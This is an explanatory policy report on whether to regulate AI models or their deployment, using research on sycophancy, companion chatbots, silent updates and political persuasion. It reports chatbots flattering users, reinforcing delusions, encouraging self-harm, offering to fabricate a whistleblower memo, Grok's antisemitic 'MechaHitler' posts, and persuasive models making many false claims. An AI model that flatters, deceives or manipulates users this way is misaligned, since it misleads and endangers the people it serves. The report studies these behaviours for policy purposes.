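# Regulating How AI Is Deployed Rather Than Which Models Are Built: Social Harms and the Rules Aimed at Them

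## Models, deployment settings and the harms at issue

Governments can regulate how companies train AI systems or how anyone deploys them to the public. Rules about training depend on the system itself, such as how much computing power went into it or what it can do in tests. Rules about deployment depend on the product and its effect on people, such as whether a chatbot tells users they are talking to a machine, whether software may post to social media without a person's approval, or whether an app will turn a photograph of a classmate into a nude. Lawmakers have passed both kinds of rules, and they disagree about which kind fits which harm. Much of that disagreement is about how much of a given harm comes from the trained system and how much from the conditions under which people encounter it.

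### From a trained network to a product

A model is the trained network itself, before anyone builds it into a product. The company that trains it is called the developer. During pre-training, the network learns patterns from billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts. Post-training then shapes how the model responds. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, does this. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.) OpenAI first trains the model further on ideal answers written by people or existing models. The model then produces its own answers,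 OpenAI scores them with a set of "reward signals", and further training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. The signals cover accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer.

The company or person that puts a model into a product or service is the deployer. Sometimes the developer is also the deployer. OpenAI, for instance, develops the model GPT-5 and deploys ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters, web access and links to other applications. Other deployers use models they did not train. They may pay for an API, the programming interface through which their software sends requests to a developer's model and gets replies. The model stays on the developer's servers, and the developer can cut a customer off. Or they may use an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run. The developer cannot recall those files,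 and whoever holds them can remove safeguards and run the model where nobody is monitoring its use.

Deployers steer a model with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user usually does not see. The same model can act as a terse programmer under one prompt and a flirtatious vampire under another. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. In an account of the document, OpenAI describes a chain of command that includes its own rules and the instructions of "developers" and users. OpenAI uses "developers" to mean deployers, the outside firms that build on its models.

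### Five settings, four products

A model's deployment configuration consists of the five settings under which it reaches people: the interface and its instructions, the user data and memory available to the model, the length and frequency of conversations, the channel that carries the output, and the degree of automation.

Suppose a developer trains one model, and identical copies of it are used in four ways. Software firms call it through a coding API that writes and repairs code. It powers a general assistant with persistent memory, which stores facts about a user and feeds them into later conversations. A start-up uses it to build a companion chatbot for teenagers, which sustains a relationship with a user over many conversations. A political operator uses it to run a few thousand automated social media accounts, which post or reply without a person approving each message.

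| Setting | Coding API | General assistant with memory | Companion app for teenagers | Network of automated accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface and instructions | Code editor; brief technical instructions | Chat window; instructions to be helpful and friendly | A named character with a personality and a past | No chat window; instructions to pose as ordinary voters |
| User data and memory | The customer's code | Stored facts about work, health and family | A record of the whole "relationship" | Public profiles of the people it answers |
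| Length and frequency | Separate requests | Several short conversations a week | Hours a day, often at night | A message or two to each of very many people |
| Distribution channel | A programmer's screen | Private chat | Private chat with a minor | Public social media feeds |
| Automation | A programmer reviews the code | The user decides what to do with each answer | The app may write first | Software posts by itself |

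A chatbot's instructions can do a lot of damage quickly. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and referred to itself as "MechaHitler". The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reported that xAI blamed an outdated instruction in the system prompt, not the underlying model. The company said the instruction led Grok to mirror the tone of the posts around it. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* includes xAI's statement that the trouble began with a software update on 7 July. xAI's own explanation is probably incomplete, since a model with different post-training might not have followed such a cue so far.

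The system prompt is also only one part of an interface. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the API and the consumer website. The API answers were 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average. Adding publicly circulated copies of the hidden system prompts to the API, or adjusting its other settings, did not reliably close the gap. Companies do not reveal exactly which version of a model answers on the website, so part of the gap may come from the model itself. The consumer version is not always worse. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, found consumer interfaces generally more sycophantic than APIs, but when they gave DeepSeek both sides of the same quarrel, it told both parties they were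 in the right in 82.3% of cases through the API and only 43% on the website. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found that the direction of the difference also varied between OpenAI models.

Memory and prolonged use together make a companion app very different from a coding API, even though any single reply from it might look harmless. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions that a classifier had labelled as likely to come from teenagers. It explains attachment in three parts: the companion answers what the user has just said, it remembers earlier conversations, and it has a recognisable personality. Posters who knew that the companion was artificial still described guilt, grief and a sense of obligation towards it. Reddit posts cannot show how common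 these experiences are, but they show why a rule applied to one reply at a time would miss them.

*Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) points out that a general chatbot can become a companion in private if its defaults reward frequent use, agreement and attachment. In the simulated crises of *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), however, companion apps produced between 1.6 and 4.8 times as many red flags, such as encouragement of self-harm or shaming replies, as general-purpose chatbots did. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the type of product from the effect of the model, because a companion app may run on a different model with different post-training. The four imaginary products avoid this problem because they all run on the same network, which real products seldom do.

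Channel and automation matter most for the political operator. Getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so even excellent propaganda has very little effect if it stays in a private chat window. The operator's accounts supply the audience, along with context that the model doesn't have. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a model that refuses every request for false information. A propagandist could still ask it for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading frame afterwards.

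### Scale, trained behaviour and configuration

People who argue about "the model" in policy debates often conflate its scale with its trained behaviour. Model scale is how large a model is, usually measured by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Trained behaviour is how the model tends to respond because of its post-training. Configuration, the subject of the table above, is distinct from both and more often has its own name.

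The confusion is understandable, because for years more computing power and data predictably made models more capable. Rules that depend on a model's capability profile came to assume that this profile is mainly a product of the compute and data used in training. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) describe this assumption in *Position*, where they call such rules model-level governance. They object that deployers can now make a model more capable by adding tools or spending more computing power at the time of use, without changing the underlying model. Social harms add a further difficulty, because they depend on what a model tends to do as much as on what it can do. For example, nearly any current model can flatter a user, but models differ in how readily they do so.

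In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, with new post-training that included a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and it validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company rewrote the system prompt on the Sunday night after release, which removed much of the effect, and began restoring the earlier version the next day. A change in trained behaviour caused the problem and a change in configuration eased it, but a regulator tracking only training compute would have seen almost no change.

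Experiments across models of different sizes mostly support the separation. They usually measure size in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compared versions of the same open models before and after post-training, with 14 to 72 billion parameters. Post-training produced the tendency to drop an answer when the user pushes back, and size made little difference. In *SyPS* (2026), the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, was the least sensitive to social cues in the prompt, but models with 7 to 14 billion parameters differed widely from one another, which size cannot explain.

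The strongest contrary result comes from De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026). *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* tested 56 open-weight models of 0.3 to 32 billion parameters on questions that each model had answered correctly, applying pressure towards a wrong answer. Claiming that an expert endorsed the wrong answer worked in 55% of trials. Vulnerability depended mainly on size, and post-training often made small models more vulnerable but usually made large ones less so. However, the finding concerns verifiable facts, where larger models tend to favour the right answer more strongly and so take more pressure to sway. When someone asks a chatbot whether he should cut off his family, there is no correct answer for the model to favour. Larger models were also the safer ones in this study, so a rule covering only large models would miss the most vulnerable.

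The case for monitoring model scale is stronger for persuasion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that each tenfold increase in training compute adds about 1.8 percentage points to a model's persuasive effect, a small but steady increase.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed three openly documented model families through each training stage and traced most sycophancy to pre-training and to supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training that uses example answers. The later stage, which trains on people's preferences between answers, contributed less than is often assumed. Trained behaviour can therefore also come from earlier stages, and a developer who wants less sycophancy may have to look at the data used there.

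EU officials have made similar distinctions. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires providers to examine a model's capabilities, its propensities (such as a tendency to invent facts) and its affordances, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Propensities correspond to trained behaviour, and affordances are close to configuration. Capabilities match scale less exactly, because post-training and tools also raise them.

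### The harms, and how they differ from help with weapons

The harms at issue include manipulation, dependence and delusion. Manipulation means influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness, and researchers disagree about where it ends and honest persuasion begins. People who talk to a chatbot a great deal can become dependent on it or develop delusions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that AI companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of growing loneliness and withdrawal. Some people have developed delusions or taken their own lives after extended conversations with chatbots, though investigators had not settled the chatbots' role in those deaths when the report appeared.

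Sexualised images of real people made without their consent overwhelmingly depict women and girls. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said someone had made such an image of them. A political operator can fake public opinion by running many accounts that pose as independent citizens. Evidence of the effect is limited so far. AI companies that investigated influence operations on their services found little sign that people shared the content widely.

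None of these harms requires rare skill. Many "nudify" tools are free or cheap and need no technical knowledge, and almost any language model can write a fake comment or a flattering reply. The harm depends on how much of this material is produced, whom it targets and where it appears, and the damage builds up across many people. Help with biological or chemical weapons raises a different worry, that a model could supply expertise a novice lacks and a single success could be a catastrophe. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out such help. California's SB 53, a law for developers of the most advanced models, addresses harm of this size. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) summarises the law's definition of catastrophic risk as events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. No single conversation with a companion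 app comes near that threshold, though millions of them together may do a good deal of damage.

The contrast is not sharp. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that even the danger of a model's help with weapons depends on context, since a would-be attacker also needs materials, a laboratory and practice, and most of the attacker's questions would be ordinary biology. They wrote before 2025, when developers took precautions that suggest the companies that know their models best had become less comfortable with that argument. The EU's Code also lists harmful manipulation among the four risks that providers must always assess, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. Sexualised images can be addressed in the model too, with an unusually blunt rule. A model cannot determine whether the person in a photograph consented, as Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a correction to their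 essay, but a developer can make it refuse all nudity without losing too many legitimate uses. A similar rule would not work for fraudulent emails, because an assistant that refused to write any emails would be useless for its purpose.

### The rules in outline

Four kinds of rules govern how AI is deployed. Platform rules set out what a social network's users may post and how automated accounts must behave. Disclosure law creates a legal duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI or viewing AI-made content. Design rules for companion chatbots govern how the product works, for example what it must do when a user mentions suicide. API terms are the contract under which a developer sells access to its model, and a deployer who breaks them can lose that access.

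A model-level threshold is a level of training compute or tested capability above which a model's developer takes on extra duties. The safety chapter of the EU's Code, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, covers only general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk".

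## Measuring how much of a harm comes from the deployment

Choosing between a rule about models and a rule about deployment requires an estimate of how much the model and the deployment each contribute to the harm. Comparing real products seldom provides one, because they usually differ in both model and configuration. The standard experimental solution is to test several models in the same set of configurations, changing one thing at a time.

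Let h(m, c) be how often, or how strongly, model m shows a harmful behaviour in configuration c, averaged over a fixed set of test conversations. Testing two models, A and B, in two configurations, 1 and 2, gives four values of h. Three comparisons between these values matter.

- The model effect is h(A, c) − h(B, c), the difference between the models in one configuration.
- The configuration effect is h(m, 1) − h(m, 2), the difference that the configuration makes to one model.
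- The interaction is the configuration effect for A minus the configuration effect for B.

If the interaction between model and deployment is zero, the deployment adds the same amount of harm whichever model it uses. If the interaction is large, a configuration that makes one model more harmful may have no effect on another, or may make it less harmful.

### ChatGPT through the chat window and through the API

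*LLM Spirals of Delusion* fits this design. The team, mostly at Princeton University, tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, each through the chat window and through the API, with 14 conversations of 20 turns for each of the four combinations, or 56 in all. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user, a trusting person drawn to odd ideas. Its instructions let it follow the chatbot into delusion but not lead the chatbot there. The opening messages concerned vaccine and UFO conspiracies, the beginnings of mania, and home-made scientific theories. Research assistants copied every message between Kimi K2 and the chat window by hand.

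Two human assistants and GPT-5 graded each reply for four negative behaviours (sycophancy, escalation, harmful advice and reinforcing delusions) and four positive ones, such as pushing back or referring the user to help. In one conversation about vaccines, ChatGPT-4o offered to write a fictional whistleblower memo about mislabelled vials and then a fake official denial to go with it. The graders scored each instance from 1 (mild) to 3 (strong), and a reply could contain several, so h here is an intensity, the average total score per reply. The table gives the human graders' scores for negative behaviour, with standard errors in brackets.

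| Negative behaviour per reply | API | Chat window | API minus chat window |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 12.70 (1.48) | 7.40 (1.33) | 5.30 |
| ChatGPT-5 | 1.95 (0.65) | 2.26 (0.42) | −0.31 |
| 4o minus 5 | 10.75 | 5.14 | 5.61 |

The right-hand column shows the configuration effects, and the bottom row shows the model effects. ChatGPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as in the chat window, while ChatGPT-5 behaved slightly better through the API. The interaction between model and configuration, 5.61, is larger than either configuration effect.

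This makes it hard to say what share of the harm comes from the deployment. The gap between 4o through the API (12.70) and ChatGPT-5 in the chat window (2.26) is 10.44 points. Moving 4o into the chat window first removes 5.30 points and replacing the model then removes another 5.14, so the deployment accounts for about half the gap. Replacing the model first removes 10.75 points and the move to the chat window then adds back 0.31, so the deployment accounts for none of it. Both calculations are correct. Averaging them attributes about a quarter of the gap to the deployment, which is not its share for either model.

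The estimates are rough because each of the four groups has only 14 conversations. If the groups are independent, the published standard errors imply a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 9.2 for 4o's configuration effect and −1.8 to 1.2 for ChatGPT-5's. The reversal for ChatGPT-5 may be chance. The difference between the two models' effects (the interaction, about 1.4 to 9.8) probably isn't, at least when measured in points. The evidence for it is weaker when the effects are measured as ratios, because ChatGPT-5's scores are so low that a small change is a large proportion of them.

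The configuration also affected some behaviours more than others. More than half of 4o's 5.30 points came from reinforcing delusions, which fell from 6.59 through the API to 3.57 in the chat window. Sycophancy barely changed, from 1.98 to 1.66. Referrals to outside help scored 0.02 through the API and 0.81 in the chat window. From these data, a regulator worried about flattery would conclude that the model matters and the interface hardly does, while one worried about people in crisis would conclude that both matter a great deal.

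The grading adds further uncertainty. The two human graders' scores for individual behaviours correlated at 0.41, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They agreed well about referrals to help (0.68) and hardly at all about harmful advice (0.09), and each grader's scores were closer to GPT-5's than to the other human's. The main results held whichever grader's scores the team used, so the ranking of 4o and ChatGPT-5 is more reliable than any single number in the table.

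A harder problem is that "chat window" and "API" each combine many settings and may not use the same model. OpenAI's documentation described the API endpoint for ChatGPT-5 as pointing to the version then used in ChatGPT. But the company had announced that it might pass sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a slower reasoning model, and nothing indicates that this routing happens when someone queries 4o through the API. If GPT-5 answered some of the 4o chats, part of the 5.30 points is an effect of the model. A router is a deployment decision, so a rule about products should count its benefit, but an experiment meant to hold the model fixed should exclude it.

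### Larger comparisons

Wang and colleagues, at Stanford, ran a much bigger test of the same contrast, with seven systems from three companies and nine benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Six of the benchmarks measure knowledge and reasoning, and the other three cover social bias, factual reliability and sycophancy. They sent each question to the website and the API within seconds of each other and repeated everything five times. They opened a fresh conversation for every question and turned off memory and other personalisation.

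All seven systems were less accurate on the website than through the API, by an average of 3.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.2 to 5.6). Wang and colleagues compared the gap for GPT 5.4 Thinking, which averaged about five points, with the 4.5 points separating two successive versions, GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Instant, when both ran through the API. The comparison is a little generous. The 4.5 points are an average that ignores direction, and the newer version scored lower on eight of the nine benchmarks. One test, WinoGrande, which asks what the blank in a sentence refers to, also contributes a lot to the gap for GPT 5.4 Thinking, because the model scored 19 points lower on it through the website. Without WinoGrande the average gap falls to about 3.3 points, still as large as many differences that companies advertise.

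For social harms, the breakdown by benchmark is more informative than the average. The gap was 0.3 points on school science questions and 1.6 on arithmetic problems, but 11.9 on moral sycophancy, which means telling both parties to a quarrel that they are right. Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided doing so in 72.6% of quarrels through the API and 44.2% on the website. The configuration therefore had much more effect on whether a model flattered people than on whether it could do sums, which is roughly what one would expect if consumer products come with instructions to be warm.

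When Wang and colleagues added the circulated system prompts to the API, the average size of the gap across all benchmarks fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points, but the sycophancy scores changed a lot. The table shows how often each system avoided siding with both parties.

| System | API alone | API with circulated system prompt | Website |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 67.6% | 56.5% | 70.6% |
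| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 84.8% | 73.4% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, fast mode | 85.8% | 55.9% | 66.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 75.9% | 66.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.2% | 88.0% | 68.1% |

The first two columns measure the effect of configuration more cleanly, because they use the same endpoint and differ only in the instructions. For Gemini, the instructions alone made a 30-point difference. The third column shows why using the circulated instructions is a poor substitute for testing the product. They brought GPT 5.4 fairly close to the website's result, but moved Gemini past it and Claude Opus away from it. The circulated prompts may be incomplete or out of date, and outsiders can't see the other layers between the model and the screen. Changing the randomness of the output made no significant difference in any of eight tests, and changing the amount of reasoning made a significant difference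 in only one of eight.

Klem and Peters tested whether the effect of the interface depends on the system, using 57,000 responses from four systems to accounts of personal conflicts. They measured moral sycophancy and whether the chatbot validated the user, softened criticism, or accepted the user's framing of events. On all four measures, the effect of the interface differed significantly between systems. Pooled across the measures, ChatGPT was sycophantic in 81.6% of cases on its website and 63.6% through the API, Claude in 63.8% and 45.4%, and Gemini in 57.4% and 47.1%. DeepSeek was less sycophantic on its website (60.5%) than through the API (68.3%). Repeating the website test three times gave the same conclusion in 15 of 16 comparisons, so random variation between replies is an unlikely explanation.

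The two teams disagree about one system. Klem and Peters found ChatGPT 5.3 more prone to moral sycophancy on the website, by 24.2 points. Wang and colleagues, using quarrels from the same collection, found GPT 5.3 Instant slightly less prone to it there, by 3 points. The Stanford team used ChatGPT Enterprise accounts and 100 pairs of stories, while the Utrecht team used 1,000 pairs and asked for a verdict without explanation. Any of these differences could matter, as could the date. Even "ChatGPT 5.3 on the website" is apparently too loose a description to determine h.

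### Silent updates

The value of h also depends on when someone measures it, because companies can change the model or the configuration without changing the name. The Princeton team took its opening messages from SpiralBench, an automated benchmark. When the benchmark's creator tested the same ChatGPT-5 endpoint in mid-August 2025, it produced roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive. In early October, with the same 14 openings and GPT-5 again doing the grading, positive behaviour exceeded negative by a similar margin. ChatGPT-4o's results hardly changed between the two dates, so a change at OpenAI is a more likely explanation than a change in the test procedure.

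An update can also change the public version of a chatbot without changing the version available through the API. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim about "ethnic genetic interests" from 0 to 100. In late October 2025, Grok 4's ratings on the web ranged from 10 to 92. By the second week of November, they ranged only from 70 to 75. The average through the API was 24.8 both times, so an auditor who checked only the API would have missed the change. In the meantime, Elon Musk had reposted a message about an update to Grok's system prompts, but xAI published no documentation.

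Three months later, the newer Grok 4.1 Fast scored the claim at 75 through the API, while thirteen of fifteen attempts on the web returned a zero with no explanation. Scarso and colleagues read the zeros as a malfunction, since the web versions that did more reasoning gave moderate scores with explanations. These results cover only one claim and a small number of web trials. The October answers also varied so much that the rise in their average, from 33 to 71, is less informative than the sudden end of the variation. The later gap between the API and the web, about 70 points, is far larger than the spread within either.

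Outsiders can detect some of these changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends a single letter to an endpoint and records the probabilities it assigns to possible first words of a reply. If those probabilities shift by more than their usual variation, something behind the endpoint has changed. In laboratory trials, the test could detect a single step of further training. Running it hourly would cost about 14 cents a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The team monitored 189 endpoints for over four months and found, for example, nine changes among the 14 run by the hosting company Fireworks.

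The test works only where the API reveals those probabilities, as 23% of reachable endpoints on one large gateway did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a later method that needs only the text of the replies. Neither method shows whether a change made the model more dangerous or only cheaper to run, so an alarm is a reason to test the model again.

Companies could make this much easier by letting outsiders verify which model version is running. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documentation of nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering an API request was the one described in those results. Of the seven companies with a chatbot, none disclosed which dated version was serving it. DeepSeek kept one API name through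 ten documented releases in nineteen months. The paper scored only what companies disclose, so a company with a low score may still keep good internal records. Verification is technically possible. The hosting service Replicate labels each version with a code computed from its contents, which lets an auditor check later that nothing has changed.

### From measured behaviour to injury

These studies all measure what chatbots write, while the law is mostly concerned with what happens to people. The two can be roughly connected by multiplying the number of people who use a model in configuration c by how strongly the harmful behaviour appears there (h) and how likely that behaviour is to injure the person who meets it. The likelihood of injury also depends on the configuration. A flattering remark can get the same score whether it is made to a programmer about code or to a sleepless teenager,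 but it is probably more likely to injure the teenager.

None of the tests above estimates that likelihood. The simulated user in the Princeton audit followed instructions to be suggestible, and the team did not calibrate it against real conversations. Real people may end a conversation sooner or continue for far more than 20 turns, and they may use accounts with the memory features that the audit switched off. Some of the graded behaviour is also ambiguous. Klem and Peters note that softening criticism can be ordinary tact, and that the Reddit verdicts used in their test are not a moral gold standard.

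High marks can also mislead. In one Princeton conversation, ChatGPT-5 urged a simulated user to seek help until the user reported calling a crisis line, riding in an ambulance and arriving at hospital, all while still typing. The chatbot continued to respond encouragingly. A regulator can reasonably treat a high h as a warning and a sharp fall in h as an improvement, even without knowing how many injuries either represents.

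### What this means for rules that rely on API tests

Researchers test models through the API because it is cheap and easy to control. According to a review that Klem and Peters cite, 96% of 113 sycophancy studies relied mainly or entirely on the API. Such evidence can lead a regulator to overestimate or underestimate a harm. The Princeton figures for 4o would have overstated what ChatGPT users encountered, and most of the sycophancy figures from Stanford and Utrecht would have understated it.

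Whether a chatbot's website or its API does worse can also depend on the harm. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, found that Gemini and ChatGPT moderated sensitive statements differently on their websites than through their APIs, and Klem and Peters report that the websites were stricter. A chatbot's website may thus refuse more hate speech than its API but also flatter more people. Because the gap varies by model and by behaviour, no fixed correction can turn an API score into a product score.

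How much this matters depends on the rule. If a rule set a limit of 10 points of negative behaviour per reply on the Princeton scale, ChatGPT-4o would fail through the API and pass in the chat window. A rule that required only that a new model behave better than its predecessor would be less affected, since ChatGPT-5 beat 4o by a wide margin in both. But rankings can also be unreliable when models score close together. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between the seven systems' rankings through the API and on the website.

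The API is also a real configuration, because other companies build products on it. A start-up might build a companion app by adding its own system prompt, memory and filters to a developer's API. The developer can learn something useful about its post-training by testing the bare endpoint, but the start-up's users use only the finished app, so that is the relevant thing to test for them.

Finished products are hard to test. OpenAI offers no API that returns the answer a ChatGPT user would see on the web, according to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025). Auditors therefore have to copy messages by hand or automate a browser, and the automation breaks whenever the site changes and may violate its terms. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking in some way, usually through clauses about competing products that might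 cover benchmarking. They propose a legal safe harbour for testing done in good faith and in the public interest.

Abraham and Bucknall also propose three triggers to replace vague duties to report "material" changes. A large shift in tested capability or in refusals would require a full new evaluation. A measurable drift in behaviour under an unchanged name would require updated documentation. Any change to a deployment component, such as the system prompt, a filter or the router, would require a logged disclosure within a fixed time. The third trigger is the one that would have caught an undocumented change to Grok's instructions, whatever its effect on the API. They acknowledge that companies could game the first two by tuning a product to the reference tests, and suggest rotating the tests or keeping some private.

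Their scheme assumes that a company hosts the model and can log its own changes. The developer of an open-weight model can't see what others change in their copies, so it can't disclose those changes. In that case, only the deployer can report the configuration or submit it for testing.

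## Personalization: persuasion and agreement

A chatbot with information about its user could pick the arguments most likely to change that person's mind. It could also simply agree with whatever the person already thinks, which is known as sycophancy. People debating policy tend to call both "personalisation", but personal data adds very little to a chatbot's ability to persuade, while it makes most models noticeably more agreeable.

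### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated a statement about one issue from 0 to 100, talked for two to ten turns with a model instructed to argue for a fixed position, and then rated the statement again. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in percentage points (pp).

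These experiments allowed a direct comparison of the main suspected causes. The last column shows whether each concerns the model's scale, trained behaviour or deployment configuration.

| Change | Added persuasive effect | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | 1.59 pp | Model scale |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o, at the same scale | 3.50 pp | Trained behaviour |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.94 pp (GPT-4o), 3.60 pp (GPT-4.5) | Configuration |
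| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 pp (from 8.34 to 10.60) | Configuration |
| Personal data about the participant | 0.43 pp | Configuration |

Personal data comes last by a wide margin, although Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of using it. In the simplest, the model's prompt contained the participant's opening score and written reasons for it. They also trained models further on conversations, about half of which came with the participant's opinions and nine other details, such as age, education, party and trust in AI. Finally, they gave the same details to a second model that helped choose the replies. Pooled, these methods added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, an increase of about a twentieth. No method added more than one point in any experiment.

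Larger models are more persuasive, most clearly among models that the team post-trained identically, where a tenfold increase in compute added 1.83 points. Among commercial models, which each company post-trains in its own way, the gain was 0.32 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.76 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.51) or Grok-3 (9.05), both of which outsiders believe to be considerably larger. The team extrapolates that a hundredfold increase in compute would add 3.19 points, less than the gap between two versions of GPT-4o. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, also found that persuasiveness varies by developer. In their experiments with 19,145 people, Claude models persuaded the most and Grok the least.

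Talking with GPT-4o persuaded people 41% more than reading did, and talking with GPT-4.5 persuaded them 52% more. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained.

### Choosing the most persuasive reply

The team also tried to build a more persuasive system. They collected 56,283 conversations in which they knew how far the participant's opinion had moved, and trained a copy of GPT-4o, called the reward model, to predict that movement from the conversation so far. In new conversations, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn, the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the top-scoring one.

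On open-weight models, this added 2.32 points to an effect of 7.3. It made a small Llama model as persuasive as a much larger commercial one, which is a problem for rules based on model size. On commercial models it added only 0.63 points to an effect of 9.8, perhaps because their candidate replies are similar, which leaves less to choose from. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added a negligible 0.26 points.

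Hackenburg and colleagues class the reward model as post-training, but it selects among replies at the time of use and leaves the network that writes them unchanged. They applied it to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 without having either model's weights. A political consultancy with API access could presumably do the same, and the developer's tests of its own model before release would not reveal it.

### Persuasive claims and accurate ones

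Every model received one of eight instructions about how to argue, and the most effective was to present plenty of facts and evidence. Moral reframing, which argues from the other person's values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the other person's views before arguing, both did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Both depend on understanding the listener, so their results fit the weak result for personal data. If people mostly respond to information, and in much the same way, tailoring arguments to them can add little.

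The number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between experimental conditions. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 more points of persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when instructed to use information, and fewer than 10 otherwise.

Many of the extra claims were wrong. The team used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and on a sample its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Across all conditions, 81% of claims were accurate. The newer GPT-4o's accuracy was 62% when it was instructed to use information and 78% under the other instructions. In the same comparison, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The reward model lowered the open-weight models'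 accuracy by 2.2 points, and the newer GPT-4o's accuracy was 12.5 points lower than the older version's.

Falsehoods don't seem to make chatbots more persuasive. When the team told one large Llama model to use fabricated information, its share of false claims rose by 2.5 points and its persuasive effect, if anything, fell. The errors look more like a by-product of making many claims. If so, a rule against false claims would make persuasive chatbots more accurate without making them much less persuasive.

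With every setting chosen to maximize persuasion, the models moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate. But the participants were paid, and it is unclear how many voters would spend nine minutes arguing with a political chatbot, or what it would cost a campaign to find them.

### Why some studies find larger effects of personal data

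The best-known contrary result comes from Salvi and Gallotti (2025), *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. In their experiment, 900 people debated either a human or GPT-4, and some opponents were told the participant's gender, age, education, employment, ethnicity and political affiliation (Gizmodo, *AI Gets Really Good at Debating When It Knows Who You Are*). When GPT-4 with these details and human opponents were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. The paper also expresses this as 81.2% higher odds of greater agreement after the debate.

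The 81.2% compares GPT-4 holding personal data with human opponents, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues compared GPT-4 with and without the data. *AI's new power of persuasion*, from the Swiss university EPFL, describes the 81.2% comparison the same way. Gizmodo reports that without the data GPT-4 performed indistinguishably from the humans. That suggests the data helped, but a clear result in one condition and an unclear one in another do not establish a difference between them, particularly with about 75 people in each of the 12 conditions. The interval around the 81.2% is also wide, running from 26.0% to 160.7%.

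*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites the figure as the gain over a persuader without personal data, and as evidence of a consensus that personalisation is decisive. But its experiment gives personal data to every model, so it can't test that premise.

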